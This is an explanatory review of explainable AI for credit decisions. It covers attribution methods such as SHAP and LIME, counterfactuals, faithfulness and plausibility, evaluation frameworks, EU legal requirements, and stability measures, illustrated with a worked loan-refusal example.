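# Desired properties of explanations in AI systems: trust, reliance, interactivity, stability and robustness

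## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into ways of showing people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. A training procedure fits the model to past examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The result may be a few coefficients that anyone can read, or a "black box" with millions of numbers too complex to interpret. Explanations matter most where the output affects someone who may object to it, as in medicine, criminal justice and credit.

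Researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is. In *Explainability in Context*, Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) collect several definitions, including a text or picture relating parts of the input to the prediction, a list of the features that contributed to the prediction, and an interaction between two parties. They add that an explanation that satisfies a developer may be useless to a bank customer.

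In lending, for example, a model reads an application and returns the probability that the borrower will default, and a loan officer looks at that score and decides whether to approve the loan. A rejected applicant may ask why. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act both require the lender to give a reason.

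Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system of this kind on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. Their worked example is a 34-year-old applicant who earns $92,000 a year, rents a home, has no earlier default on file, and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model estimates a 94% probability of default, far above the study's cut-off of 36%. Suppose the officer refuses the loan and the applicant asks why.

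### Five answers to one applicant

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its part in the output. For this applicant, the numbers include +0.33 for the size of the loan, +0.12 for renting, −0.07 for the venture purpose, −0.06 for income and −0.01 for age. A plus sign means that the feature pushed the risk up, so the problem is mostly the size of the loan. An attribution usually compares the applicant with an average one and describes the score as it stands, so it is not advice about what to change. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), which presents a system that guides people through credit-score charts by conversation, warns that its attribution chart does not predict what happens if the applicant changes something.

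A counterfactual explanation gives the score a model would have returned if some of its inputs had specified different values and the rest had stayed the same. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the standard example of a lender that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, but would have offered it if the income had been £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible. But the smallest change may be one the applicant can't make, such as being older, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time.

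The form of an explanation matters too. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented a credit decision to expert participants as two rules. One gave the conditions for the refusal, and the other stated that the class would change to "good credit" if the checking account exceeded 0.50. The second rule is a good counterfactual, but its threshold is on a rescaled axis that bank customers never see.

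The lender could also show a similar past case, such as the file of an earlier renter who borrowed a full year's income and defaulted. For some models, such cases fully explain the decision. The textbook section *Properties of Explanations* gives the example of a nearest-neighbour model, which scores a new applicant by looking up the most similar old ones. With any other model, someone has to choose a measure of similarity, and the old file alone does not show which shared traits counted.

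Another form of explanation is the text rationale, a few sentences of ordinary prose. Pratama and Tseng had a small language model write one from the attributions. The text listed the applicant's age, income and home ownership as the causes of the high risk, and the venture purpose as raising it further. It reads well but is wrong, as the attribution above shows. Financial institutions are experimenting with this approach for relationship managers, call-centre staff and compliance officers, according to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026). A language model that makes the decision itself can also write its own rationale, either as free text or as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that precedes its answer. Sun (2026) studies both in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

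Finally, an engineer might describe the model's internal parts. The lending model of Pratama and Tseng contains four groups of decision trees and one neural network, each of which produces its own probability, plus a small network that combines the five. A description at this level would report what each part produced for the applicant and how the small network combined these outputs into 94%. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine neural networks in finer detail, looking for groups of units that respond to a recognisable pattern. Descriptions of internal parts help someone who has to repair the model, but are much less useful to the applicant.

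### Where the numbers in an attribution come from

The simplest source of an explanation is the gradient, the slope of the model's output at the applicant's data. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed this use in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009). The gradient's sign for a feature shows whether the predicted probability would rise or fall if that feature increased slightly, and its size shows how steeply. The output of a model made of decision trees changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and the gradient has to come from a smooth approximation of the model.

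According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), research on credit scoring mostly studies two other methods, SHAP and LIME. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. The calculation starts from the average score, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when it is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The values add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

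In an invented example, the average score is 22%. Knowing only the loan size moves it to 50%, knowing only the income moves it to 16%, and knowing both moves it to 40%. The loan size adds 28 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its value is the average, +26. Income subtracts 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is −8. Adding both values to the average score gives the final score (22 + 26 − 8 = 40). The lending model's 17 input columns can be ordered in about 356 trillion ways, so software has to estimate the average from a sample.

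LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) fits a local surrogate, a simple stand-in that only has to resemble the model near one applicant. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the model's output for each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. The procedure doesn't require access to the model's internals.

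### The explainer is a separate thing

Each of these procedures is an explainer, which an engineer adds to a model and which has its own settings and errors. Lundberg and Lee make this separation explicit by treating every explanation as a second, simpler model that approximates the first, since only a simple model can serve as its own explanation.

When an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie in the model or in the explainer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94% on examples held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Here the odd explanation correctly exposed a bad model. In the lending study, by contrast, the feature that LIME ranked first across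 the explained cases came eleventh under SHAP. Both explainers were applied to the same model, so the model cannot account for the whole disagreement.

One response is to use a model that people can read directly, without a separate explainer. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reviews a long line of such work in credit, including scoring systems that add up a few small whole numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting without evidence that a model is interpretable. Researchers once regarded attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that, so claims of built-in interpretability need the same tests as any other explanation.

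Even an accurate account of the model can mislead about the decision. In the lending study, a record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 features by attribution. Pratama and Tseng point out that the lender's internal loan grade, which ranked second, already reflects the default. A default can therefore affect the decision more than its own rank suggests. A refusal letter based on the top attributions would leave out the default, even though it lowered the applicant's grade.

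### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it. An explanation can easily have one without the other, though the literature often conflates them. A convincing but unfaithful explanation is harmful because readers act on it.

The text rationale for the venture applicant is such a case. It said that age, income and venture purpose all raised the risk, when the attributions showed them lowering it. It also left out the size of the loan, which was the largest factor by nearly three to one. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model's general expectations about credit overrode the numbers in its prompt. That fits the error about venture purpose, since a venture loan sounds speculative, but not the error about income, where expectation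 and attribution both pointed towards lower risk. This is one audited case and gives no failure rate, but it shows that a language model can misreport the numbers even when its prompt contains the right ones.

A loan officer probably could not tell from the text alone whether an explanation was faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since a person who could tell would already understand the model. They also rule out testing whether an explanation improves users' decisions. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Sun accordingly treats usefulness, which she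 calls utility, as a third quality beside the other two.

### What people expect when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He complained that most XAI researchers had relied on their own intuitions rather than this research.

Miller found that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and philosophers call that alternative the foil. The right answer depends on the foil. If the venture applicant asks why the loan was refused rather than approved, the size of the loan is a fair answer. But the applicant may be comparing the refusal with a loan given to a colleague on the same salary, or with an approval from the same bank last year. Income cannot explain the difference from the colleague. SHAP's built-in foil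 is the average applicant, which may not be the comparison anyone is asking about. Not all philosophers accept that every explanation is contrastive. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that Ruben thinks traditional theories can handle contrasts without a special account, but it concludes that contrastive explanations are still worth pursuing because they are easier to produce than a full account of a model.

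People also explain an event by picking one or two of its many causes, and they favour abnormal ones. Faulty seals explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger better than atmospheric oxygen does, though the explosion needed both. People therefore expect short explanations, but these leave out some of the factors behind a decision. The prompt in the lending study included only the four largest factors for each applicant, which on average accounted for 72% of the total attribution.

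People usually explain things in conversation, where they can fit what they say to what the listener already knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants explained why a student had assaulted someone at school, and they shifted their explanations towards causes they believed the listener didn't know about. A fixed printout cannot adapt to its reader in this way. Miller also notes that the person explaining may have different aims from the person asking, and may prefer a convincing reason to the true one to win trust. For example, a lender that wants fewer complaints has an incentive to give applicants the more convincing reason.

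### Different properties, different tests

Some desired qualities, such as stability and robustness, belong to the explanation itself. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the loan application changes in a small, ordinary way, and robust if it holds up even under the worst small change, including a deliberate one. A computer can test both without a loan officer by altering the application, running the explainer again and comparing the results.

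Interactivity is a property of the exchange between a person and the system. The officer or the applicant can question the explanation, adjust it, or use it to correct the model. The applicant who asks about a colleague on the same salary needs a system that accepts that question. Evaluators can test interactivity by asking the system such questions and examining its responses.

Trust and reliance are effects on people. Trust is an attitude of expecting the system to help when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. An officer may tell an interviewer that the model is worthless and still refuse everyone it scores as risky, so measuring reliance requires a record of the officer's decisions on cases where the right answer is known.

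## Choosing which properties an explanation must have

Researchers have published many lists of properties that explanations should have. The lists range from four properties to 29, and they often use the same word for different things. Nobody can test for all of these properties, so whoever sets the requirements for a lender's explanations has to choose among them.

### Why accuracy is not enough

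Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. He argued that people want explanations even when they can measure how often a model is right, because accuracy leaves out things they care about. He found five of these in the literature: trust, causality (clues about cause and effect in the world), transferability (whether the model still works when conditions change), informativeness (help for a human decision-maker), and fair and ethical decisions.

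One of his examples of transferability is a borrower who improves their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. Their credit score rises, but they are no more able to repay. A counterfactual explanation that recommended this change would be faithful to the model and useful to the applicant, but the lender would lose money on it.

Lipton also thought that an explanation of a decision should contain falsifiable claims, and that the person affected should have a way to contest them. He left open how to prove that an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing".

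Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that the need for explanations comes from incompleteness, meaning that the people who set up the problem could not fully specify what they wanted. For example, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to list every way a model could be unfair. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which a probability can express. They saw no need for an explanation where errors have no serious consequences, or where people have studied a problem well enough to trust the system without one. One of their examples is sorting mail by postal code.

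### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim also divided the ways of testing an explanation into three levels, which later surveys still use.

An application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. For example, loan officers would use the explanations to decide on applications, and the evaluator would check whether they caught more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the strongest evidence and costs the most.

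A human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might read an application and an explanation, then predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Or they might also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. These tasks are cheaper than real ones, but success in them may not carry over. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues which found that how well people simulate the model's output is a poor predictor of how well they do in real tasks.

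A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for quality instead of human participants, such as the explanation's length or how much the explanation changes when the input changes. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level of evaluation mainly for methods already validated in experiments with people, or for methods too immature to test with people.

Tests that don't need human participants are still worth running first. If an attribution changes completely when the applicant's income rises by one dollar, evaluators can tell that something is wrong without recruiting loan officers. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the explanation helps, though, because a stable attribution may still be useless to loan officers.

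### From goals to properties

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 publications and sorted researchers' reasons for wanting explanations into nine goals. Five are Lipton's in some form. The other four are confidence, accessibility (letting non-experts take part in developing a model), interactivity and privacy awareness. Their main addition was to identify who each goal matters to. Fairness, for instance, matters most to regulators and the people affected by the decisions.

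The review lists more than a hundred papers under informativeness, nine under trustworthiness, eight under interactivity and one under privacy awareness. Trustworthiness has few papers even though several authors call it the primary aim of explainable AI. These counts reflect researchers' stated goals, which may have little to do with what users need.

A goal is hard to test directly. For example, nobody can tell by inspecting an attribution whether it will make lending fairer. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) instead collects twelve properties of the explanation itself, all with names beginning with "Co".

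| Property | What it means | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true to the model (faithfulness) | The size of the loan really did raise the score |
| Completeness | It covers everything the model did | Four factors with 72% of the attribution fall short |
| Consistency | The same input gets the same explanation (repeatability) | A second run gives the same reasons |
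| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations (stability) | An extra $100 of income barely alters the reasons |
| Contrastivity | It distinguishes this outcome from others | It answers "why refused and not approved?" |
| Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand | A threshold on a rescaled axis fails |
| Compactness | It is short | It gives four reasons, not 17 |
| Composition | Its format and wording are clear | The lender chooses a chart, a rule or a sentence |
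| Confidence | It states how certain the model or the explanation is | It warns that the score is a rough estimate |
| Context | It suits the user's needs | It suggests a change the applicant can make |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already believe (plausibility) | A high income lowers the risk |
| Controllability | The user can influence it (interactivity) | The officer can ask about a smaller loan |

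Nauta and colleagues then checked how researchers had evaluated their own methods in 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020, each of which introduced a way of explaining models. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotes, meaning examples that looked sensible and that the researchers may have hand-picked. The review also found that 58% evaluated their method quantitatively and 22% ran a study with users. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field of application.

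Researchers relied less on anecdotes over the period, but their measurements were narrow. In 73 papers they measured only one property, often coherence, which is not evidence of faithfulness.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) started instead with the people who have a stake in an AI system. For *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, they searched more than 100 publications for demands that explanations were supposed to satisfy, found 29, and assigned them to five groups: users, developers, affected parties, deployers (who decide to bring a system into use) and regulators. In lending, for example, loan officers are users and loan applicants are affected parties. Users want a system they can work with and trust to the right degree. Affected parties want fair and ethical treatment, and enough information to consent to it.

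Their table also records the limited evidence for each demand. For trust, 67 publications asserted that explanations would help without testing the claim. Another 11 tested it. Two found an effect, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

Langer and colleagues point out that an explanation can help someone find out whether a system is fair, but doesn't make the system fairer. This matters when writing requirements, because a lender that promises fairness through explanations can keep that promise only if someone acts on what they reveal. They also doubt that every demand is justified. If a job applicant learns exactly why they scored badly on a selection test, later applicants may be able to game it. Lipton's example of the borrower with the higher credit limits raises the same problem.

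The shortest list comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) propose that a system should (1) give evidence or reasons for its outputs, (2) give explanations that its intended audience can understand, (3) give explanations that correctly reflect how it works, and (4) operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough.

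The first NIST principle sets no standard of quality by itself, so a system could satisfy it with a nonsensical explanation. The fourth, knowledge limits, concerns the system more than the explanation. A model built to score personal loans should decline to score a company, even if it could explain the score well. Stability, robustness and interactivity are not among the four principles, so a lender who adopts them has to add these properties.

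### One word, several meanings

Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, call a model stable if ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not mislead it, and robust if it can withstand disturbances that may be deliberate. Both are properties of the model, whereas continuity, in the list by Nauta and colleagues, is a property of the explanation.

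A stable model can have an explanation that lacks continuity. Suppose the venture applicant corrects a small mistake in the stated income. The model returns 94% again, but the explainer now puts renting first and the size of the loan second. The model is stable in Rojat and colleagues' sense, but the explanation lacks continuity. If the correction had instead moved the score from 94% to 60%, the model would be unstable, and a faithful explanation should change too. Nauta and colleagues therefore apply continuity only to small changes that leave the model's response nearly the same.

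Rojat and colleagues give a reason to test the model first. If a little noise can radically change what the model does, an explanation of one output is valid only for that example.

"Confidence" is used even less consistently. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as a generalisation of robustness and stability, although Liao and colleagues use robustness as another name for stability. Rojat and colleagues use "confidence" for the probability that a prediction is right, and Nauta and colleagues use it for whether the explanation reports such a probability.

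A supplier could exploit this confusion without lying. If the contract says that "the system shall be stable", the supplier can show that the scores barely move under noise and never test the explainer. A usable requirement specifies what is being tested, what changes, and what has to stay the same. For example, it could say that when one field of the application changes by less than 1% and the score moves by less than one percentage point, the top three features in the attribution must stay the same. The numbers are only illustrative, but the requirement is specific enough to test.

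### What experts and users rank highest

Liao and colleagues asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 online crowd workers with investing experience which properties they would want explanations to have for particular uses. Each specialist considered one of five applications, including evaluating loans, while the crowd workers all considered an AI system that assists with personal investments. Participants rated 12 properties from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for each use.

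Three of the uses appear in the loan case, where a developer improves the model, an officer uses it to support decisions, and an auditor checks it. The table shows average ratings for seven of the properties.

| Property | Improving the model (specialists only) | Supporting a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.88 | 3.97 |
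| Communicating uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Openness about the explanation's own limits | 4.06 | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 4.06 | 3.93 |

Faithfulness ranked first overall, and by a clear margin for auditing. Completeness scored almost a point higher for auditing than for decision support, which makes sense, since an auditor can't approve a model after seeing only part of how it works. People also cared a great deal about uncertainty and the limits of the explanation. Liao and colleagues note that research had largely neglected both, and they knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates uncertainty.

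The two groups disagreed about interactivity. For supporting a decision, the specialists rated it highest of all the properties (4.29), while the crowd workers ranked it seventh (3.81). The crowd workers rated personalisation higher than the specialists did across all uses (3.88 against 3.14). Liao and colleagues suggest that users may prefer a system that gives the right explanation without being asked to one they have to question. They also suspect that their field's enthusiasm for interactivity had influenced the specialists.

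These are opinions about imagined situations, from a small sample, and Liao and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly between the five applications, but with only about seven specialists per application, this is weak evidence that the ratings also hold for loans. More important here, the survey did not include the case of a refused applicant who wants to use an explanation to contest the decision.

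Liao and colleagues propose scoring a method on each property, weighting each score by the property's rated importance for the intended use, and adding up the results. This is a reasonable way to compare acceptable methods, but a poor way to decide whether a method is acceptable, because a high score for ease of understanding could make up for a false account of the model. It is better to require a minimum level of faithfulness than to treat it as one of the weighted properties.

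### What European law requires

The law requires some properties regardless of what the lender prefers. The European Union's AI Act treats systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and appropriately use its output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and the people responsible for it must be able to interpret the output, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

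*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person may demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a loan officer makes with the help of a score.

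These provisions start on different dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many obligations for high-risk systems. Under the amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Articles 13 and 14, applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses with that deadline. Systems in service before then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

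The right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. It would be unwise for a lender to base its compliance plan on the argument that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are also postponed, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027.

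The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing (Article 22) and entitles people subject to such decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved (Article 15). These rules can still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

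In a February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-information company, the court explained what applicants can expect. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

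In explainable AI terms, the phrase "actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful, and the rejection of the formula requires it to be understandable to people. The court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. The ruling sets no test of stability, but a lender that gave contradictory reasons to two nearly identical applicants would have trouble showing that it had actually applied both sets of reasons.

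### Working backwards from the harm

It is easier to choose which properties to require after identifying who will read the explanation, what decision they will make with it, and what harm could result if it is bad. A long list of properties doesn't show where to stop. The property to require is the one whose absence would cause that harm, and the test should detect its absence before anyone gets hurt.

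After the refusal, the venture applicant must decide whether to contest it, change something and reapply, or give up. If the letter gives renting as the reason when the real reason is the size of the loan, the applicant might spend years saving for a house and then be refused again. A faithful explanation would prevent this harm. A computer can partly test for faithfulness by applying the change the letter suggests, running the model again, and checking whether the decision changes. The applicant must also understand the letter. Testing that requires people, so the evaluator could show the letter to volunteers and ask them what would have led to an approval.

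The letter can also harm the lender if it recommends a trick like raising a credit limit. The lender can prevent this by suggesting only changes that affect the ability to repay, or by changing the model so that it no longer rewards the trick. A vaguer explanation would also protect the lender, but it would harm the applicant and probably break the law.

The same questions give different answers for the other three people.

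| Person | Decision | Harm of a bad explanation | Properties to require | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Follow the score or overrule it | Approves a loan that defaults, or refuses a sound applicant | Appropriate reliance; clear uncertainty; answers to follow-up questions | Officers decide past cases with known outcomes, with and without the explanation; evaluators put typical questions to the system |
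| Applicant | Contest, change something or give up | Wastes money on the wrong change, or accepts a mistaken refusal | Faithfulness; stability; ease of understanding | Make the suggested change and rerun the model; compare the reasons given to similar applicants; ask readers what would change the decision |
| Developer | What to repair | Repairs a part that works and leaves the fault in place | Faithfulness; repeatability | Plant a known fault and see whether the explainer finds it; run the explainer twice |
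| Auditor | Clear the model or object to it | Passes a discriminatory model whose explanations look innocent | Faithfulness; completeness; robustness, including against the lender | Search for small changes that alter the explanation but not the score; try to build a biased model that the explainer fails to expose |

Only the auditor has to assume that someone may be trying to deceive them. A developer has no reason to make their own explainer give misleading results, so repeatability and ordinary stability are usually enough. But if the lender publishes its explanations as evidence of fairness, it has a motive to find an explainer that makes the model look fair, so the auditor needs the stricter test.

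One explanation is unlikely to serve all four people, so the lender can produce several explanations of the same decision, provided that they do not contradict each other.

The lender should set the pass mark for each test before seeing the results, since almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. It can then run the tests that need only a computer, and recruit officers and applicants to test the explanations that pass. The table doesn't list plausibility as a requirement because a convincing explanation can still be wrong.

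## Testing whether similar cases get similar explanations

Stability tests are used to find pairs of similar cases that get different explanations. Suppose two people with nearly the same finances apply for the same loan, and the model gives them nearly the same score. If the lender tells one that the problem was debt and the other that it was missed payments, both have reason to doubt the explanation.

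The tester makes slightly changed copies of an application, for example with the income 1% higher, and runs the explainer on each copy. The tester measures how far each new explanation is from the original and divides that distance by the size of the change to the application. Without the division, an explainer could look worse merely because someone tested it with bigger changes.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this procedure into a measure called the local Lipschitz estimate:

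$$\hat{L}(x)=\max_{\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

Here x is the original application, x′ is a changed copy within distance ε of x, and e(x) is the list of attributions for x. The double bars stand for straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences across features. The estimate is the largest ratio among the copies, so a lower value means a more stable explainer. The features need a common scale first, or a $1,000 change in income would count a thousand times as much as a one-year change in age.

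Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted explanations to be stable for two reasons. An explanation that is valid for one input should stay roughly valid for similar inputs. People also use explanations to predict what the model would do with a slightly different input, which fails if the explanation changes too. When they added ordinary noise to images of handwritten digits, the model's predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, and those from LIME sometimes changed dramatically. They think no single value of their stability estimate is ideal, and use it only to compare explainers.

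### Two applicants on either side of a switch

Suppose a model's risk score is the larger of two numbers, a debt score and a missed-payment score. Applicants A and B both have 0.50 for missed payments, but A has 0.51 for debt and B has 0.49. The two applications are 0.02 apart, and the model gives A a risk of 0.51 and B a risk of 0.50.

For A, a tiny increase in debt raises the risk by the same amount, while a tiny change in missed payments does not change it. The gradient is therefore 1 for debt and 0 for missed payments. For B, these two values are swapped.

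The Shapley values need a baseline to stand in for any feature not yet revealed. With a baseline of zero, A's debt adds 0.51 to the risk if it is revealed first and 0.01 if it is revealed second, an average of 0.26. Missed payments add 0.50 if revealed first and nothing if revealed second, an average of 0.25. For B, the same calculation gives 0.245 for debt and 0.255 for missed payments.

| Explanation (debt, missed payments) | Applicant A | Applicant B | Distance between explanations | Distance divided by 0.02 |
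|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.41 | 71 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 0.26, 0.25 | 0.245, 0.255 | 0.016 | 0.8 |

The gradient is about 90 times less stable by this measure, but it is perfectly accurate because it reflects the model's actual switch from one score to the other between A and B.

The figure of 71 also depends on how far apart the tester places the two applicants. With debt scores of 0.501 and 0.499, the gradients are still 1.41 apart but the applications are only 0.002 apart, so the ratio is 707. The ratio grows without limit as the gap shrinks, so a Lipschitz estimate means little unless the tester also reports the distance between the inputs.

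The Shapley values for A and B are almost identical, but debt has the larger value for A and missed payments for B. If the lender prints only the main reason, the two letters will contradict each other, as they would with the gradient. Whether a test catches this depends on how it measures the distance between explanations. Cosine similarity, which compares the overall direction of two lists of numbers, is 0.999 for the two sets of Shapley values, where 1 is a perfect match. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features, is −1, the lowest possible score. The right measure depends on what the reader is shown, because someone who sees both bars on a chart will find the explanations almost identical, while someone who gets only one reason will find them opposite.

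Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, found that the choice of measure can matter less when the aim is to compare explainers. They recomputed their stability scores with three distances, including straight-line and cosine distance, and the order of the explainers barely changed. None of the three was a rank measure.

The result also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on choices like this one, and that studies should report them. If the baseline in the example is 0.50 for both features instead of zero, A's Shapley values become 0.01 and 0, and both of B's become 0. The ratio falls to 0.5, which looks like an improvement, but B's explanation now gives no reason.

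### What to divide by

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that the Lipschitz estimate takes for granted that a model treats similar inputs alike. A neural network can put two similar applications in the same class by quite different internal routes. They proposed three measures, starting with relative input stability:

$$\text{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

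The numerator is now the percentage change in each attribution, because explainers produce numbers on very different scales. The denominator is the percentage change in each input, and the small constant ε<sub>min</sub> prevents division by zero. The tester uses only copies that the model puts in the same class as the original.

Relative representation stability uses the same numerator but divides by the percentage change in the network's internal values, such as the outputs of a hidden layer. Relative output stability divides by the change in the model's raw output, the number it computes before converting it to a probability. Despite the names, a higher value on any of these measures means a less stable explanation.

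The table applies each measure to the Shapley values of A and B, which change by 5.8% and 2%, or 6.1% when combined as a distance. For the internal values, suppose the network computes the risk as the missed-payment score plus any amount by which debt exceeds that score. This excess falls from 0.01 to zero, a change of 100%.

| Measure | Divides by | What the tester assumes | Result for A and B |
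|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Distance between the inputs | The model treats nearby inputs alike | 0.8 |
| Relative input stability | Percentage change in the inputs | The same, and percentages make sense for every feature | 1.6 |
| Relative representation stability | Percentage change in the internal values | Internal values reflect how the model reasons | 0.06 |
| Relative output stability | Change in the raw output | Similar outputs come from similar reasoning | 6.1 |

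The measures' results differ a hundredfold for the same pair of applicants and the same explainer, so a threshold for one measure is useless for another. The representation result is low because the model's internal values changed much more than the explanation did. It also depends on how the network computes the maximum, so another network could produce the same scores and Shapley values by a different internal calculation and get a different result.

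A percentage change is undefined when the starting value is zero, and the formula doesn't handle this case. The gradient for A contains a zero, and so do the inputs for an applicant with no past defaults. Anyone who uses these measures on credit data has to choose a way to handle zeros and report it.

Agarwal and colleagues tried the measures on three datasets, including the records of 1,000 clients of a German bank. They explained 100 test cases from each dataset and made 50 slightly noisy copies of every case. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, was the most stable.

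### When the explanation ought to change

The main objection to all these tests is that a faithful explanation has to change when the model's behaviour does. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first splits on whether a feature is above or below a threshold. Inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, where the model may use totally different features, and a correct explainer should report that. *ExSum* concludes that robustness generally conflicts with correctness.

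*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that an explainer is perfectly stable if it gives the same explanation for every case, even if that explanation is wrong. Sengupta and colleagues tested such an explainer. It got a perfect stability score, but a simple model built on its top-ranked features had no predictive power. The top-ranked features from an ordinary gradient-based explainer, which was less stable, accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome.

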